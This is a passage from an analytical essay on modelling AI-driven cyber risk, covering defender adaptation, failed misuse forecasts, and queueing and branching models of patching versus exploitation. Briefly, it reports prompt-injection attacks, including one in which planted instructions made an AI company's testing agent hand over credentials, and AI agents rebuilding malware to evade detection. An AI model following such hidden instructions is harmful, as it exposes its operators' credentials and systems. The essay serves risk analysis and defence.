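Higher losses give defenders a reason to buy more protection. Suppose better protection costs a firm $20,000 a year and prevents 80% of its losses from extortion. If the firm expects to lose $10,000 a year, the protection would save only $8,000, so the firm doesn't buy it. If AI triples the expected loss to $30,000, the same protection saves $24,000 and is worth buying. An estimate that holds defenses fixed leaves out that purchase and so overstates the firm's losses.

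After SaferAI published its cyberattack models, a critic suggested that defenders who were losing too much money would improve their defenses. The modelers agreed and said the biggest drawback for now was probably that their models are static.

The critic and the modelers disagreed about how to account for defenders' reactions. The critic wanted to ask experts for the total yearly damage, since they would take those reactions into account. The modelers answered that experts often interpret even narrow questions differently, so with a broad one each might picture a different scenario. The modelers could build the reactions into the model, but then experts would have to estimate even more quantities, and poor estimates might cancel the benefit. The critic thought it worse to leave out something that could change the result massively. The modelers would eventually like to use both methods and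 check the detailed estimates against the broad ones.

The exchange does not show how large the error is. The critic also pointed out that very profitable attacks would become far more frequent. The models leave this out too, which makes their estimates too low.

Defenders have less motive to act when they don't bear the losses. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about social media, where companies have felt little pressure to design safer products, partly because it is hard to trace a particular harm back to them. Other defenders lack the means. In a follow-up for the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the poorly defended. They want governments to pay for AI-assisted security testing there and for rewards to people who report flaws in these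 organizations' systems. They also call the US government's record on this kind of investment underwhelming, so their case for better defenses is largely a recommendation rather than a forecast.

### Whether defenses arrive in time

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle of three steps. Society first identifies and assesses a risk, then identifies and compares possible responses, and finally puts the best ones into practice and measures how well they work. The results feed into the next assessment. They use "resilience" to mean the capacity to carry out this cycle.

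A delay at any of the three steps can lengthen the response lag. AI's part in a harm is often indirect, which slows the first step. With smoking, the third step was slow, and governments took decades to act after the danger was widely known. Early information can shorten the lag or even let defenders move first. Before AI tools for finding flaws had spread, two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, funded work on protecting infrastructure. Developers can also give defenders time to prepare by releasing a model in stages.

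The normal-technology view creates a difficulty for the third premise. If organizations adopt AI slowly, they will also be slow to defend themselves with it. Attackers can skip much of the adoption process, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, because a criminal doesn't have to redesign workflows or satisfy regulators before trying a new tool. One possible reply is that a few defenders can protect many others. When an email provider improves its filter, all its customers benefit without adopting anything themselves.

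The history that Kapoor and Narayanan cite supports both sides. Automated tools have long searched for software flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download them, and they became standard equipment for defenders. But when self-spreading malware was new, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. A risk estimate that assumed fixed defenses might have been about right for that brief period but far too high for the years that followed.

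Some people find reassurance in the history of war, where deaths show no clear long-run trend despite centuries of new weapons. This could mean that defense has usually kept up. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* objects that deaths in conflict don't measure how hard it is to attack or defend, because they also depend on how often countries choose to fight. A weapon that greatly favors attackers might reduce deaths by frightening everyone into peace.

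### Forecasts that did not come true

If defenders usually respond in time, many warnings about AI misuse should have turned out too pessimistic. Several did, but defenders' responses explain at most some of those cases.

In June 2018 the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof bet that a deepfake, a realistic fake video made with AI, would disrupt an election campaign somewhere by the end of the year. The video had to get more than two million views before anyone exposed it, according to Political Wire's *Will Deepfakes Disrupt the Midterm Elections?* (2018). That December, *Don't Worry About Deepfakes. Worry About Why People Fall for Them* (Hwang, 2018) noted that no deepfakes had appeared in the US midterms. Defenses might explain the result if deepfakes had circulated and failed, but their complete absence suggests that hardly anyone was trying.

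The warnings were louder before the 2024 elections. According to the Munich Security Conference, the World Economic Forum ranked AI-generated misinformation as the second most likely cause of a global crisis that year. Hany Farid, who studies manipulated media at Berkeley, worried about a "bombshell" fake just before or after the US vote. Michigan Public (2024) reported in December that the feared wave of AI-generated misinformation hadn't really materialized.

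Defenders had prepared this time. Sixteen US states had passed laws on AI in elections, and a federal agency had issued guidance to election officials, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. A political consultant who commissioned a deepfake of President Biden was fined $6 million, which may have deterred others. Frazier (2025) credits AI companies and public policy with helping to protect the elections. The R Street Institute, a think tank, gives three reasons why the fakes that circulated caused no widespread disruption, the first of which is months of public warnings.

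Other explanations fit the same facts. Gizmodo's *Deepfakes Had Little Impact on 2024 Elections Because They Aren't Very Good* (2024) attributes their limited effect to poor quality. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* concludes that technology was never the main problem in political misinformation. The explanations also overlap, since a crude fake is less likely to fool viewers who expect one. Comparing countries that prepared with countries that did not would be more informative than looking at the United States alone.

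AI-written phishing is a clearer case. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, looked for a surge in phishing after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The FBI saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023. The nonprofit Anti-Phishing Working Group's count rose gradually until March 2023 and then fell suddenly, which the group attributed to the closure of Freenom's free domain name program. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what limited phishers, although they allow that attackers may just have been slow to adopt AI. The closure took away free domain names that phishers needed, but nothing suggests that it was a response to AI.

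Their other example is research on adversarial examples, images with small, calculated changes that cause an AI system to misidentify them. Thousands of papers have examined these images since 2013, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda know of no documented case in which criminals used them to do harm in a working system. People who want to fool a camera use simpler methods, such as wearing a mask.

In most of these cases, then, the forecasters seem to have overestimated how many attackers would use the new capability, rather than how often their attempts would succeed. A modeler who credits defenders whenever a predicted harm doesn't appear may lower the estimated success rate instead of the estimated number of attackers, and could badly underestimate the harm once attackers do start using the capability.

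Some of the forecasts may simply have been early, as an article in the AI Incident Database suggested about the 2018 deepfake scenarios. In its first tally of AI-linked fraud, the FBI counted more than $893 million in losses for 2025, out of almost $21 billion for all internet crime reported to it, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. The security company SOCRadar thinks the tally is probably too low, because many victims may not realize AI was involved.

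## The case that fixed defenses understate risk

Fixed-defense estimates of risk can also be too low, because a firm's protection depends on what attackers do as well as on its own defenses. Attackers could therefore succeed against a firm with today's defenses more often than the extortion groups' 5% rate.

If a defense is strong, even a small drop in its effectiveness matters. Suppose an email filter stops 95% of fraudulent messages, but only 90% when they are better written. Twice as many messages then reach employees. If every attack starts with such a message and the later steps work as often as before, the groups' success rate doubles to 10%, and the harm rises from $300 million to $600 million a year.

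Protection can decline in four main ways. AI can make an existing check less effective, attackers can study a defense and change their methods, defenders can create weaknesses by using AI themselves, and improvements can reach only some defenders, leaving attackers to target the rest.

### Checks that AI makes less effective

Some defenses work only because attacks take skill or effort. An unusual computer system is safer than a common one if an intruder needs weeks to understand it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, concludes that obscurity no longer protects anyone, because AI can quickly make sense of an unfamiliar system.

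Investigators have lost a useful clue for the same reason. A sophisticated attack used to suggest a government or a large criminal group, but in one of Anthropic's cases, a single activist used custom tools built with AI's help to attack 42 organizations connected with European politics, and got inside at least 14. *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) makes a similar point about a Chinese espionage group that used AI to expand its collection of malware. If others do the same, investigators will find it much harder to identify attackers by grouping attacks with common features. Attackers who don't expect to be identified have less reason to fear prison or sanctions, so the number of attackers may rise as well as their success rate.

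A careful modeler can account for much of this while still assuming fixed defenses, as Murray and colleagues do through their questions to experts. The error arises when a modeler keeps the old success rate and changes only the number of attempts, as in the $300 million estimate.

Many defenses also work equally well whether the attacker is a person or an AI system. Anthropic says none of the operations it describes depended on an entirely new technique, and lists stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched devices among the methods. An update that fixes a flaw closes it to both kinds of attacker. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) suggests a similar remedy for disinformation. Nobody can reliably detect much AI-generated content, but publishers can get better at proving where genuine content came from, and that proof stays useful as fakes improve.

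### Attackers who study the defense

Asking experts about current defenses only at the start of the year misses what attackers learn during the year. Security software often recognizes malware by its signature, a feature of a file that analysts have already identified as malicious. Spies once built a set of tools, used it until defenders had signatures for it, and then had to pay for new tools.

Anthropic found a Russian espionage group that had automated the work of keeping its malware undetected. The group targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly government and defense bodies in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected the malware. If a product did, the agents altered and rebuilt the malware until the product no longer detected it, then prepared the new version for use. The human operators stepped in mainly to refine the process.

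The speed of rebuilding matters even if defenders respond as they did before. Suppose a security company needs 10 days to detect each new version of an attacker's malware. An attacker who needs 30 days to build a replacement has working malware for 10 days out of every 40, or 25% of the time. If AI cuts the rebuilding time to one day, that rises to 10 days out of every 11, or 91% of the time.

Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden of this contest back to defenders, but it says only that attackers can "at least in theory" get around detections faster than defenders produce them. The evidence from security companies is mixed. ReversingLabs says it had identified the group's malware weeks before Anthropic published its report. It received five versions of one component in 25 days. Each had a different digital fingerprint, so a defense that looked for exact matches had to be updated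 every time. But a comparison of the code showed only two distinct variants, so software that looked for similar code would have had to be updated only once. ReversingLabs sells malware analysis, so it has a commercial interest in this finding, and its data cannot show whether AI produced the versions.

Attackers may also overrate their own tools. Yellow's *Hackers Used Claude To Engineer 70 Antivirus Evasion Tactics, Sophos Finds* reports that the security company Sophos found a criminal group using AI agents to develop and test more than 70 ways of getting past security software. The group claimed its success rates were rising, but the investigators found no evidence to support this.

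A quick replacement also doesn't prove that AI made the difference. Shields reports in *To Be (A Robot) or Not to Be* (2025) that another Russian group was using new malware five days after its earlier malware became public in May 2025. Shields could not tell how long the group had been developing the new malware, and a group that keeps a replacement ready can switch quickly with or without AI.

It is unknown how common automated rebuilding has become. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and says they aren't typical. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) points out that the company gives no broader figures on the scale of misuse. Attackers who use a company's AI service also risk being discovered by that company, which is how these cases came to light. They can avoid that risk by running an open model on their own computers,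 though the best open models are less capable.

### Weaknesses that defenders add

Defenders who adopt AI to keep up may create new openings for attackers. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes a trade-off between accuracy and robustness in defenses based on machine learning. A machine-learning antivirus program learns from examples which patterns distinguish malware from ordinary files, but some useful patterns are easy to fake. Developers can make the program more robust, meaning harder to deceive, by preventing it from relying on those patterns. It then has less information and makes more mistakes, including on new malware that nobody has tried to disguise.

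An invented example shows why the choice is difficult:

| Antivirus program | Ordinary malware caught | Disguised malware caught |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for accuracy | 95% | 60% |
| Trained for robustness | 85% | 85% |

The accurate program catches more malware as long as less than about 29% of it is disguised. If 10% is disguised, a firm that chooses the accurate program misses 8.5%. But attackers can find out which program the firm uses and start disguising everything they send. The firm then misses 40%, almost five times as much, without having changed anything. The accurate program would have done better in a test against last year's malware, and the test would not have shown this risk.

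CSET advises using several different systems, including some that don't use machine learning. A firm that adds an AI detector and keeps its older checks should catch at least as much as before. The risk is greater if the firm drops the older checks to save money, or if many firms rely on the same AI tool and attackers learn to deceive it.

Some AI tools create a different kind of weakness because they can take actions as well as raise alarms. An AI agent that reads emails or web pages may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in them. Rescorla writes that nobody knows how to eliminate this risk, and that the best current practice is to assume the agent will misbehave and limit the damage it can do.

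Anthropic describes a criminal who exploited this weakness at an AI company by placing malicious instructions where the company's automated testing system would process them. The system handed over credentials for several AI services, which the criminal used to continue attacking the company and others with AI at the victims' expense. Similar attacks on about 30 other AI companies followed within four days. A firm without such a system would not have had this weakness, but a firm can also use AI agents while keeping valuable credentials out of their reach.

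AI-written code could add weaknesses simply because there is more of it. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of flaw-finding leaves this out. In the earlier example, the attacker could at first use an expected 1.6 of the program's ten flaws. Suppose AI improves both searches so that each side finds 80% of all flaws, but also triples the amount of code, with as many flaws per line as before:

flaws the attacker can use = 24 × (30 − 24)/30 = 4.8

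The attacker ends up three times better off than at the start, even though the defender now finds four flaws in five. But the fixed-defense estimate for the original program, with the same improvement in the attacker's search, was 6.4. That estimate is too high unless the code grows more than fourfold. Extra code makes a fixed-defense estimate too low only if it outweighs the improvement in the defender's search. If AI writes code with fewer flaws per line, more extra code would be needed.

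### Who gets the better defenses

A success rate of 5% is an average, and few organizations face exactly that risk. Suppose half of the extortion groups' 6,000 attempts are against well-funded firms, where 2% succeed, and half are against poorly funded firms, where 8% succeed. That gives the 300 successes in the fixed-defense estimate. The well-funded firms then buy AI tools that cut the success rate against them to 1%, while the poorly funded firms can't afford any.

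| Case | Attempts on well-funded firms | Attempts on poorly funded firms | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the new tools | 3,000 | 3,000 | 300 |
| Well-funded firms have them, attackers don't react | 3,000 | 3,000 | 270 |
| Well-funded firms have them, attackers change targets | 1,000 | 5,000 | 410 |

The number of successes has risen by more than a third, even though no firm's defenses have become worse and some have improved. A model with a single average success rate cannot show this. If the modeler also assumed that all firms had improved as much as the well-funded ones, the estimate would be 150 successes.

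AI also makes it worthwhile to attack organizations that criminals previously ignored. Anthropic notes that automation cuts the cost of an attack but leaves the possible gain much the same. If an attack costs $10,000 in labor and has a 5% chance of yielding $100,000, the criminal can expect to lose $5,000. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, the criminal can expect to make $4,000. A small firm may have been safe mainly because attacking it was unprofitable, and it could lose that protection without noticing.

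There are two objections to this argument. Smaller victims usually have less to steal, so the harm in dollars may rise less than the number of successful attacks, or even fall. Small organizations also benefit when their large suppliers improve their defenses, as with the email provider's filter. But relying on a large supplier lowers their risk only if the supplier is itself well protected, because one breach there can expose all its customers at once. In another of Anthropic's cases, criminals broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customer organizations, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

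### An attacker frozen at release

Many fixed-defense threat models also hold the attacker's AI fixed. An assessor tests the AI once, as released, and uses the result for the whole period the threat model covers. Attackers can improve their AI during that period.

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), Wei, Stroebl and colleagues measured how much difference this can make. They tested an open model, equipped with software that let it act as a hacking agent, on 36 puzzles from a competition for high school students. It solved 58% of them on average in a single attempt. They then looked for improvements that needed no more than eight hours of computing on one advanced AI chip, which cost less than $36. They gave the agent no outside knowledge or help from a stronger model.

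The researchers studied five kinds of improvement: more attempts, more steps per attempt, instructions that the agent revised after each failure, further training on its own successes, and better organization of its work. Revising the instructions helped most. Within the budget, the agent's success rate rose by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 80%. Further training on only 33 successful runs from other puzzles improved the agent's test results. Hacking suits this kind of improvement because the agent can usually tell at once whether an attempt has worked.

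In *The "Bubble" of Risk*, Wei describes a released model as surrounded by a bubble of abilities that an attacker can reach with modest effort. Testing the model as released misses those abilities. If the extortion groups' chance of success rose by 40% in the same way, the harm would be $420 million a year, matching the earlier case of declining defenses. But puzzle scores don't translate so directly into real break-ins. The study used one model, now well behind the best, and tasks far easier than breaking into a company network.

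The gains also depended on whether the agent could start again without consequences. An attacker who has copied a program can attack the copy as often as necessary, but can't do the same to a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords. Wei and colleagues found smaller gains when they assumed the attacker had only one chance. Existing defenses may therefore prevent some of the improvement that the main result suggests.

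Developers already allow for some improvement by attackers in their tests. Wei and colleagues report that OpenAI gave its o3 model 12 attempts at each task and Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 30. They recommend increasing the number of attempts and steps until the score stops rising. This would give a better estimate of what attackers will soon be able to do, while still holding defenses fixed.

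### When the losses outweigh the gains

The fixed-defense estimate is too low when protection falls by more than defensive improvements raise it. If the two effects are independent, the modeler can multiply them:

actual harm = fixed-defense estimate × increase from lost protection × reduction from better defenses

When the firms in the extortion example respond within one month, their response multiplies the harm by 0.6. Lost protection would have to raise harm by more than two thirds to outweigh that reduction. The weakened email filter would be enough because it doubles the harm, bringing the actual total to $300 million × 2 × 0.6 = $360 million.

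Rescorla thinks AI currently favors attackers in software security and may do so for some time. But a risk estimate that assumes fixed defenses may already include that advantage. It understates risk only if attackers do even better than it assumes.

Assuming fixed defenses is most likely to understate risk where much of the protection comes from a single check that depends on attacks being hard to carry out or easy to recognize. If there are several unrelated checks, AI has to weaken more than one to have the same effect.

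Risk also depends on whether attackers can practice in private. Anyone can buy a security product, so attackers can test their methods on their own copy, and defenders may not see a method until it is in use. Anthropic found a Chinese-speaking group that used AI to study a major security product in the group's own laboratory and discovered several previously unknown flaws. Defenders are better off if attackers can learn only by attacking the real target, because each failed attempt may raise an alarm or reveal the method.

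Better defenses reduce risk less when attackers can choose among many victims, because they can turn to those whose defenses have not improved. Attackers have no such option when the targets are few, identical and well funded. A modeler can tell which situation applies by estimating the success rate separately for the best- and worst-protected targets, and by asking how easily attackers could switch between the two groups.

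## Modeling attack and defense as competing rates

Correcting a fixed-defense estimate by hand requires separate estimates of the protection defenders lose and the improvements they make. A rate model calculates the combined effect from quantities that are easier to observe, such as the number of software flaws found each week and the number defenders can patch. Software flaws suit this kind of model because they form a queue, in which each flaw is found, waits for a patch and leaves once it is patched.

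### A queue of unpatched flaws

Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, treat the open flaws in a system as a queue. A flaw joins the queue when somebody creates or discovers it. It leaves when defenders patch it or attackers first exploit it, whichever happens sooner:

open flaws next week = open flaws now + new flaws − flaws patched − flaws exploited

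(The paper leaves the unit of time open, and a week will do.) The simplest version of the model has five symbols:

- N is the backlog, the number of flaws now open.
- λ is the average number of new flaws per week.
- α is the defenders' patching capacity as a share of new flaws, so they can patch up to αλ flaws a week.
- β is the intensity of attack. Attackers exploit βλN flaws a week, so they succeed more often when more flaws are open.
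- a is the AI amplification factor, which multiplies the rate of every process that AI speeds up.

Patching capacity doesn't grow with the backlog, because the same staff have to handle it whatever its size. But each flaw left open gives attackers another way in.

In the example without AI, five new flaws appear each week, defenders can patch half that number, and attackers exploit each open flaw at a rate of 0.025 a week. The backlog grows at first because patching can't keep up. As it grows, so does the number of exploits, until as many flaws leave each week as arrive:

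5 = 2.5 + 0.025 × N

The backlog therefore settles at around 100 flaws, and attackers exploit 2.5 of them a week. As long as the backlog never empties, the defenders always have something to patch, and the calculation needs only two numbers:

exploits per week = new flaws − patching capacity

The long-run number of exploits per week doesn't depend on the intensity of attack. If attackers exploited each flaw four times as fast and nothing else changed, the backlog would settle at 25 instead of 100, but they would still exploit 2.5 flaws a week, reaching each one sooner. This is because every flaw in the model ends up either patched or exploited. Many real flaws are never exploited, and faster attackers could well exploit some of those too.

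### Five cases

Yun and colleagues set the AI factor at four and simulated three cases. The table compares their results with the flow-balance calculation and adds two cases they did not simulate.

| Case | New flaws per week | Patching capacity | Exploits, calculated | Share of flaws exploited | Exploits, simulated by Yun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 50% | 2.06 |
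| AI speeds up both sides fourfold | 20 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 8.24 |
| AI speeds up only the attackers | 20 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 88% | 13.23 |
| Added: patching capacity rises eightfold | 20 | 20 | 1.1 | 6% | – |
| Added: AI-written code brings more flaws | 30 | 10 | 20 | 67% | – |

The simulated cases come out in the same order as the calculated ones, but the levels are about a fifth lower, which is hard to reconcile with the model. Once a queue has settled, flaws must leave as fast as they arrive. With five new flaws and at most 2.5 patches a week, attackers must be exploiting at least 2.5 flaws a week. Yun and colleagues describe the simulation too briefly to explain the shortfall, so the order of the cases is safer to rely on than the numbers.

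In the third case, defenses are assumed to stay fixed, and exploits rise sevenfold because flaws increase fourfold and the share that attackers reach first increases 1.75-fold. That sevenfold figure is 75% too high if defenders also become four times as fast, and about 16 times too high if their capacity grows eightfold.

In the last case, defenders have quadrupled their capacity, yet attackers exploit 20 flaws a week, more than the 17.5 in the fixed-defense case, because the extra code adds more flaws than the extra patching removes. The added capacity still prevents many exploits. With 30 new flaws a week and the old capacity of 2.5, attackers would exploit 27.5. A modeler who assumed fixed defenses and also missed the growth in code would make two errors that partly cancel.

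Yun and colleagues emphasize that exploits rise even when AI helps both sides equally, from 2.06 to 8.24 a week. That result depends on the assumption that AI also multiplies the number of new flaws. The share of flaws exploited is the same in the first two rows, because AI has sped everything up without favoring either side, as when both sides in the extortion example became three times as fast. If new flaws stayed at five a week while patching and exploitation both became four times as fast, defenders would have twice the capacity they needed, and exploits would drop to about 0.1 a week.

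### The threshold at which patching keeps up

For the fourth case, subtracting capacity from new flaws gives 20 − 20 = 0, which is too optimistic because flaws arrive irregularly. Defenders leave some capacity unused in quiet weeks, and in busy weeks flaws pile up and attackers reach a few.

The remedy is a set of balance equations. Over a long period, the backlog must rise from, say, six flaws to seven as often as it falls from seven to six. If p(n) is the share of time with exactly n open flaws, then for every n:

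20 × p(n − 1) = (20 + 0.1 × n) × p(n)

The left side is the rate at which new flaws raise the backlog to n, and the right side is the rate at which patches and exploits bring it back down. Attackers with AI exploit each open flaw at a rate of 0.1 a week, four times the original 0.025. These equations give every share as a multiple of p(0), and since the shares must add up to one, p(0) is about 5.5%. The defenders are idle that share of the time, so they patch 18.9 flaws a week and attackers exploit the other 1.1.

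The same equations show what happens at other levels of capacity, with 20 new flaws a week throughout:

| Patching capacity per week | Exploits per week |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10 |
| 15 | 5 |
| 18 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 1.1 |
| 25 | 0.35 |
| 40 | 0.1 |

Each extra patch prevents one exploit when capacity is well below 20, but above 20 few exploits are left to prevent. Yun and colleagues call this change a phase transition, and they found it in a separate simulation with 100 new flaws per unit of time. Attackers exploited about 84 of those flaws when defenders could patch a tenth as many flaws as arrived, 6.8 when they could patch as many as arrived, and 0.3 when they could patch twice as many.

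An organization's past record can therefore be a poor guide to its future. For example, an organization that can patch 40 flaws a week and receives 20 suffers an exploit roughly every ten weeks. If new flaws double to 40 a week, it suffers about 1.6 exploits a week, which is perhaps still tolerable. If they triple to 60 and it adds no capacity, attackers exploit 20 a week. Years of data from the quiet period would not reveal this, and an expert who scaled up the old exploit rate in proportion to the number of flaws would underestimate the new rate by a factor of more than 60.

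### Whether the flaws run out

In these examples, arrivals stay at their new level forever. That is reasonable if AI adds flaws by writing more code, but less so if AI mostly finds existing flaws, because the stock of old flaws shrinks as people find them.

*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models the stock of undiscovered flaws. New code and changed settings add flaws to it, while discovery and the retirement of old systems remove them. Each week people find some fraction of the remaining flaws, and AI raises that fraction. Patching keeps up in the short run if the findings that need action stay below patching capacity, and in the long run if their long-run average stays below it.

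Suppose an organization has 1,000 undiscovered flaws, finds 1% of them a week and adds ten new ones, so the total stays steady. It can patch 15 flaws a week. AI then raises the share found to 4%, and discoveries jump from 10 to 40 a week. Because only ten new flaws are added each week, the number of undiscovered flaws falls toward 250, and discoveries fall back toward ten a week. The backlog of known but unpatched flaws grows for the first 45 weeks, peaks at about 400, and takes another two years to clear. The organization's original patching capacity is eventually sufficient again, but a threat model covering only the first year would show a backlog that grew for most of that time and had barely begun to shrink.

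Whether AI causes a temporary surge of this kind may depend on how it searches. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) compares how quickly different methods find flaws over time. Simple automated testing tools find many flaws early, then almost none within months. People who report flaws to companies for rewards start more slowly, but in the model they are still finding new ones ten years later. An AI system that only speeds up simple search would run out of flaws it can find. One that searches more inventively would keep defenders busy for much longer, and Lohn and Jackson warn that developing such systems could be counterproductive for that reason. Defenders who want to fix a program's flaws before its release benefit more from a fast search than from an inventive one.

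Faghani also includes two effects that make a backlog worse than its size suggests. Overloaded staff become worse at picking out urgent flaws, and an intruder who gets into one system can move to others connected to it. In a simulation of 260 linked systems with discovery running eight times faster, doubling patching capacity lowered Faghani's measure of compromised systems to 0.66, while weakening the connections by 60% left it at 0.83. Doing both gave 0.62. The paper's discussion says weakening connections may be the more effective measure in this kind of network, but its own results show the opposite. All the inputs are synthetic, and Faghani offers the results as a check on how the model behaves, not as an estimate of real risk.

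### How well the queue fits real data

Yun and colleagues tested the full version of their model on 4,410 flaws in 260 open-source projects, recorded between December 2016 and May 2024. The flaws come from a collection called ARVO, which draws on a Google service that continuously tests open-source software. Each record says when the service reported the flaw and when the developers fixed it, so the researchers could count how many flaws were open at any moment. They then took three steps:

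1. They divided the seven and a half years into ten periods, because the backlog behaved differently at different times.
2. For each period, they estimated how many people were patching at once and how much they could patch in total.
3. They simulated the queue with those values and compared the simulated backlogs with the real ones.

The model matched the real data closely, scoring 0.107 on a measure of mismatch that is zero for identical distributions. A simulation that drew its waiting times directly from the real data scored 0.106, so the fitted formulas added almost no mismatch. The estimated number of people patching stayed between 220 and 250, but their total capacity varied about ninefold.

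This is good evidence that a queue can describe how a patching backlog rises and falls. It is weaker evidence that the model can predict a backlog, because the researchers estimated the values for each period from the same data they used to check the fit. It provides no evidence about attackers, because the records don't show whether anybody exploited a flaw. The AI factor, the results in the table of five cases, and the rule that exploits grow in proportion to the backlog are all untested.

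A companion study, *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal, 2026), tests the patching half more stringently. It applied the method to security tickets from a large logistics company that also had staffing records. Using only the tickets' opening and closing times, the model estimated the number of people working on them to within about 8% in each of three periods. Its estimates of tickets completed per day were within 10% in the two longer periods but almost 40% too high in the short one between them. So the fitted capacity reflects the team's real capacity, at least when conditions are stable. The study also shows how to add exploitation to the queue, but it had no data on exploitation either.

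The ARVO records have gaps that probably make defenders look faster than they are. *ARVO* (Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version with 6,138 flaws. It includes only flaws that Google's service had marked as fixed, so it leaves out those still open, which are likely to include some of the slowest to fix. More than 300 flaws marked as fixed still crashed the latest version of the software. In one case, the supposed fix was an edit to a documentation file, and the real one came almost two years later. The collection also keeps duplicate reports that lead back to a single patch, which exaggerates the number of arrivals. It covers only flaws that crash C or C++ programs, so it provides little evidence about stolen passwords or badly configured servers.

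The fit shows that patching times are heavy-tailed: very long delays are much more common than a typical delay would suggest. Yun and colleagues prove that this gives the backlog long memory, meaning that its size stays correlated over long periods. If the share of flaws still open after s days falls in proportion to s^−1.5, the correlation between today's backlog and the backlog h days later falls in proportion to h^−0.5, so it only halves when h quadruples. This matters regardless of what AI does, because estimates of risk without AI are usually based on two or three years of data, and a period that short may be unusually good or bad throughout.

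### Defenders who respond to the backlog

A model with fixed capacity leaves out a real security team's ability to work harder when flaws pile up. Yun and colleagues trained a program to set the patching rate according to the size of the backlog, and tested it on the real sequence of arrivals in ARVO. They limited its total patching effort to the model's estimate of what developers had actually used. The average backlog was 147 flaws, compared with 268 when effort followed the historical pattern, and the 95th percentile of the backlog fell from 772 to 379.

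Better timing thus cut the backlog by 45% without new staff or faster tools. The figure is probably an upper estimate, because the calculation assumes an organization can move patching effort freely from one month to another. Volunteers who maintain one open-source project, for example, can't save up their spare hours and use them on a different project two years later.

A patch protects users only once they install it. Lohn and Jackson modeled the race between patches and exploits, treating the writing of a patch and its installation as separate stages. In their model, the share of systems open to attack at any time after a flaw becomes public is the share still unpatched multiplied by the chance that somebody has written a working exploit. For the minority of flaws that become public before a patch exists, data from before the current generation of AI put the share open to attack at a peak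 of 41% after 55 days and at 8.5% after a year. Removing all delay in writing patches made little difference, because installation accounted for most of the wait. Making installation five times as fast helped much more. If AI produced exploits instantly, every affected system would be open to attack at first, and only faster installation would shorten the exposure.

This affects how to interpret the five cases. If patching capacity in the model means flaws that attackers can no longer use, an AI tool that writes patches eight times as fast would not raise that capacity eightfold. The ARVO data can't show the difference because they record only when developers fixed the code.

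Lohn and Jackson modeled phishing similarly, but with probabilities instead of a queue. An attacker succeeds if at least one employee clicks and no person or automated system reports any of the messages. Sending more messages raises the chance of a click but also the chance of a report, so the attacker's chance of success peaks at some number of messages.

| Case | Chance of a click per message | Best number of messages | Chance of getting in unnoticed |
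|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3% | 26 | 28% |
| AI writes the messages | 30% | 9 | 84% |
| AI writes them, and automatic detection improves from 1% to 25% | 30% | 2 | 28% |

If detection improves that much, the fixed-defense figure here is three times too high. Lohn and Jackson considered that improvement optimistic. They also assumed that each message has an independent chance of raising an alarm, which is doubtful if AI writes them all in the same style.

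### Attackers who multiply

Yun and colleagues' queue counts each flaw once, no matter how many victims attackers compromise through it. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2026 campaign in which an attacker used hundreds of AI agents to exploit newly disclosed flaws in PaperCut's software and compromised at least 440 installations in 48 countries. In the October paper, Cosandal and colleagues instead count every time attackers exploit a flaw before defenders patch it.

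Each new flaw starts a race. The defenders have to discover it, after which it waits its turn for a patch. Meanwhile attackers discover it too, and every active attacker draws in others, for instance by sharing a method. Each attacker exploits the flaw once and then moves on. Mathematicians call this a branching process, and use similar ones to describe epidemics. Three rates decide the outcome:

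- attacker growth, which is the rate at which each attacker draws in new ones minus the rate at which attackers exploit the flaw and leave
- the rate at which defenders discover flaws
- spare patching capacity, which is the patching rate minus the rate at which new flaws appear

The expected number of exploits per flaw is finite only if attacker growth is below both of the other rates. Suppose the number of attackers on a flaw doubles every week, and 40% of the flaws open at the start of a week are still open at the end. Each week then contributes 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 times as many exploits as the week before, so the total stays finite. If 60% stay open, each week contributes 1.2 times as many as the last, and the total grows without limit. Most flaws are still exploited only a few times, but the average is infinite because a few flaws stay open for a very long time while the attackers keep multiplying.

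In the paper's example without AI, attacker growth is 0.15, the discovery rate is 0.25 and spare patching capacity is 0.20, which gives an expected 34 exploits per flaw. When Cosandal and colleagues let AI double the capabilities of both sides, the expected number becomes infinite because attackers multiply faster than defenders discover flaws, even though patching is now more than fast enough.

The result depends heavily on what doubles. Cosandal and colleagues double the rate at which attackers draw in others, but not the rate at which attackers exploit a flaw and leave, so attacker growth more than triples. They also leave the number of new flaws unchanged. The last three rows of the table apply their formula to cases they did not report.

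| Case | Attacker growth | Discovery rate | Spare patching capacity | Expected exploits per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 34 |
| Both sides double, as in the paper | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.20 | infinite |
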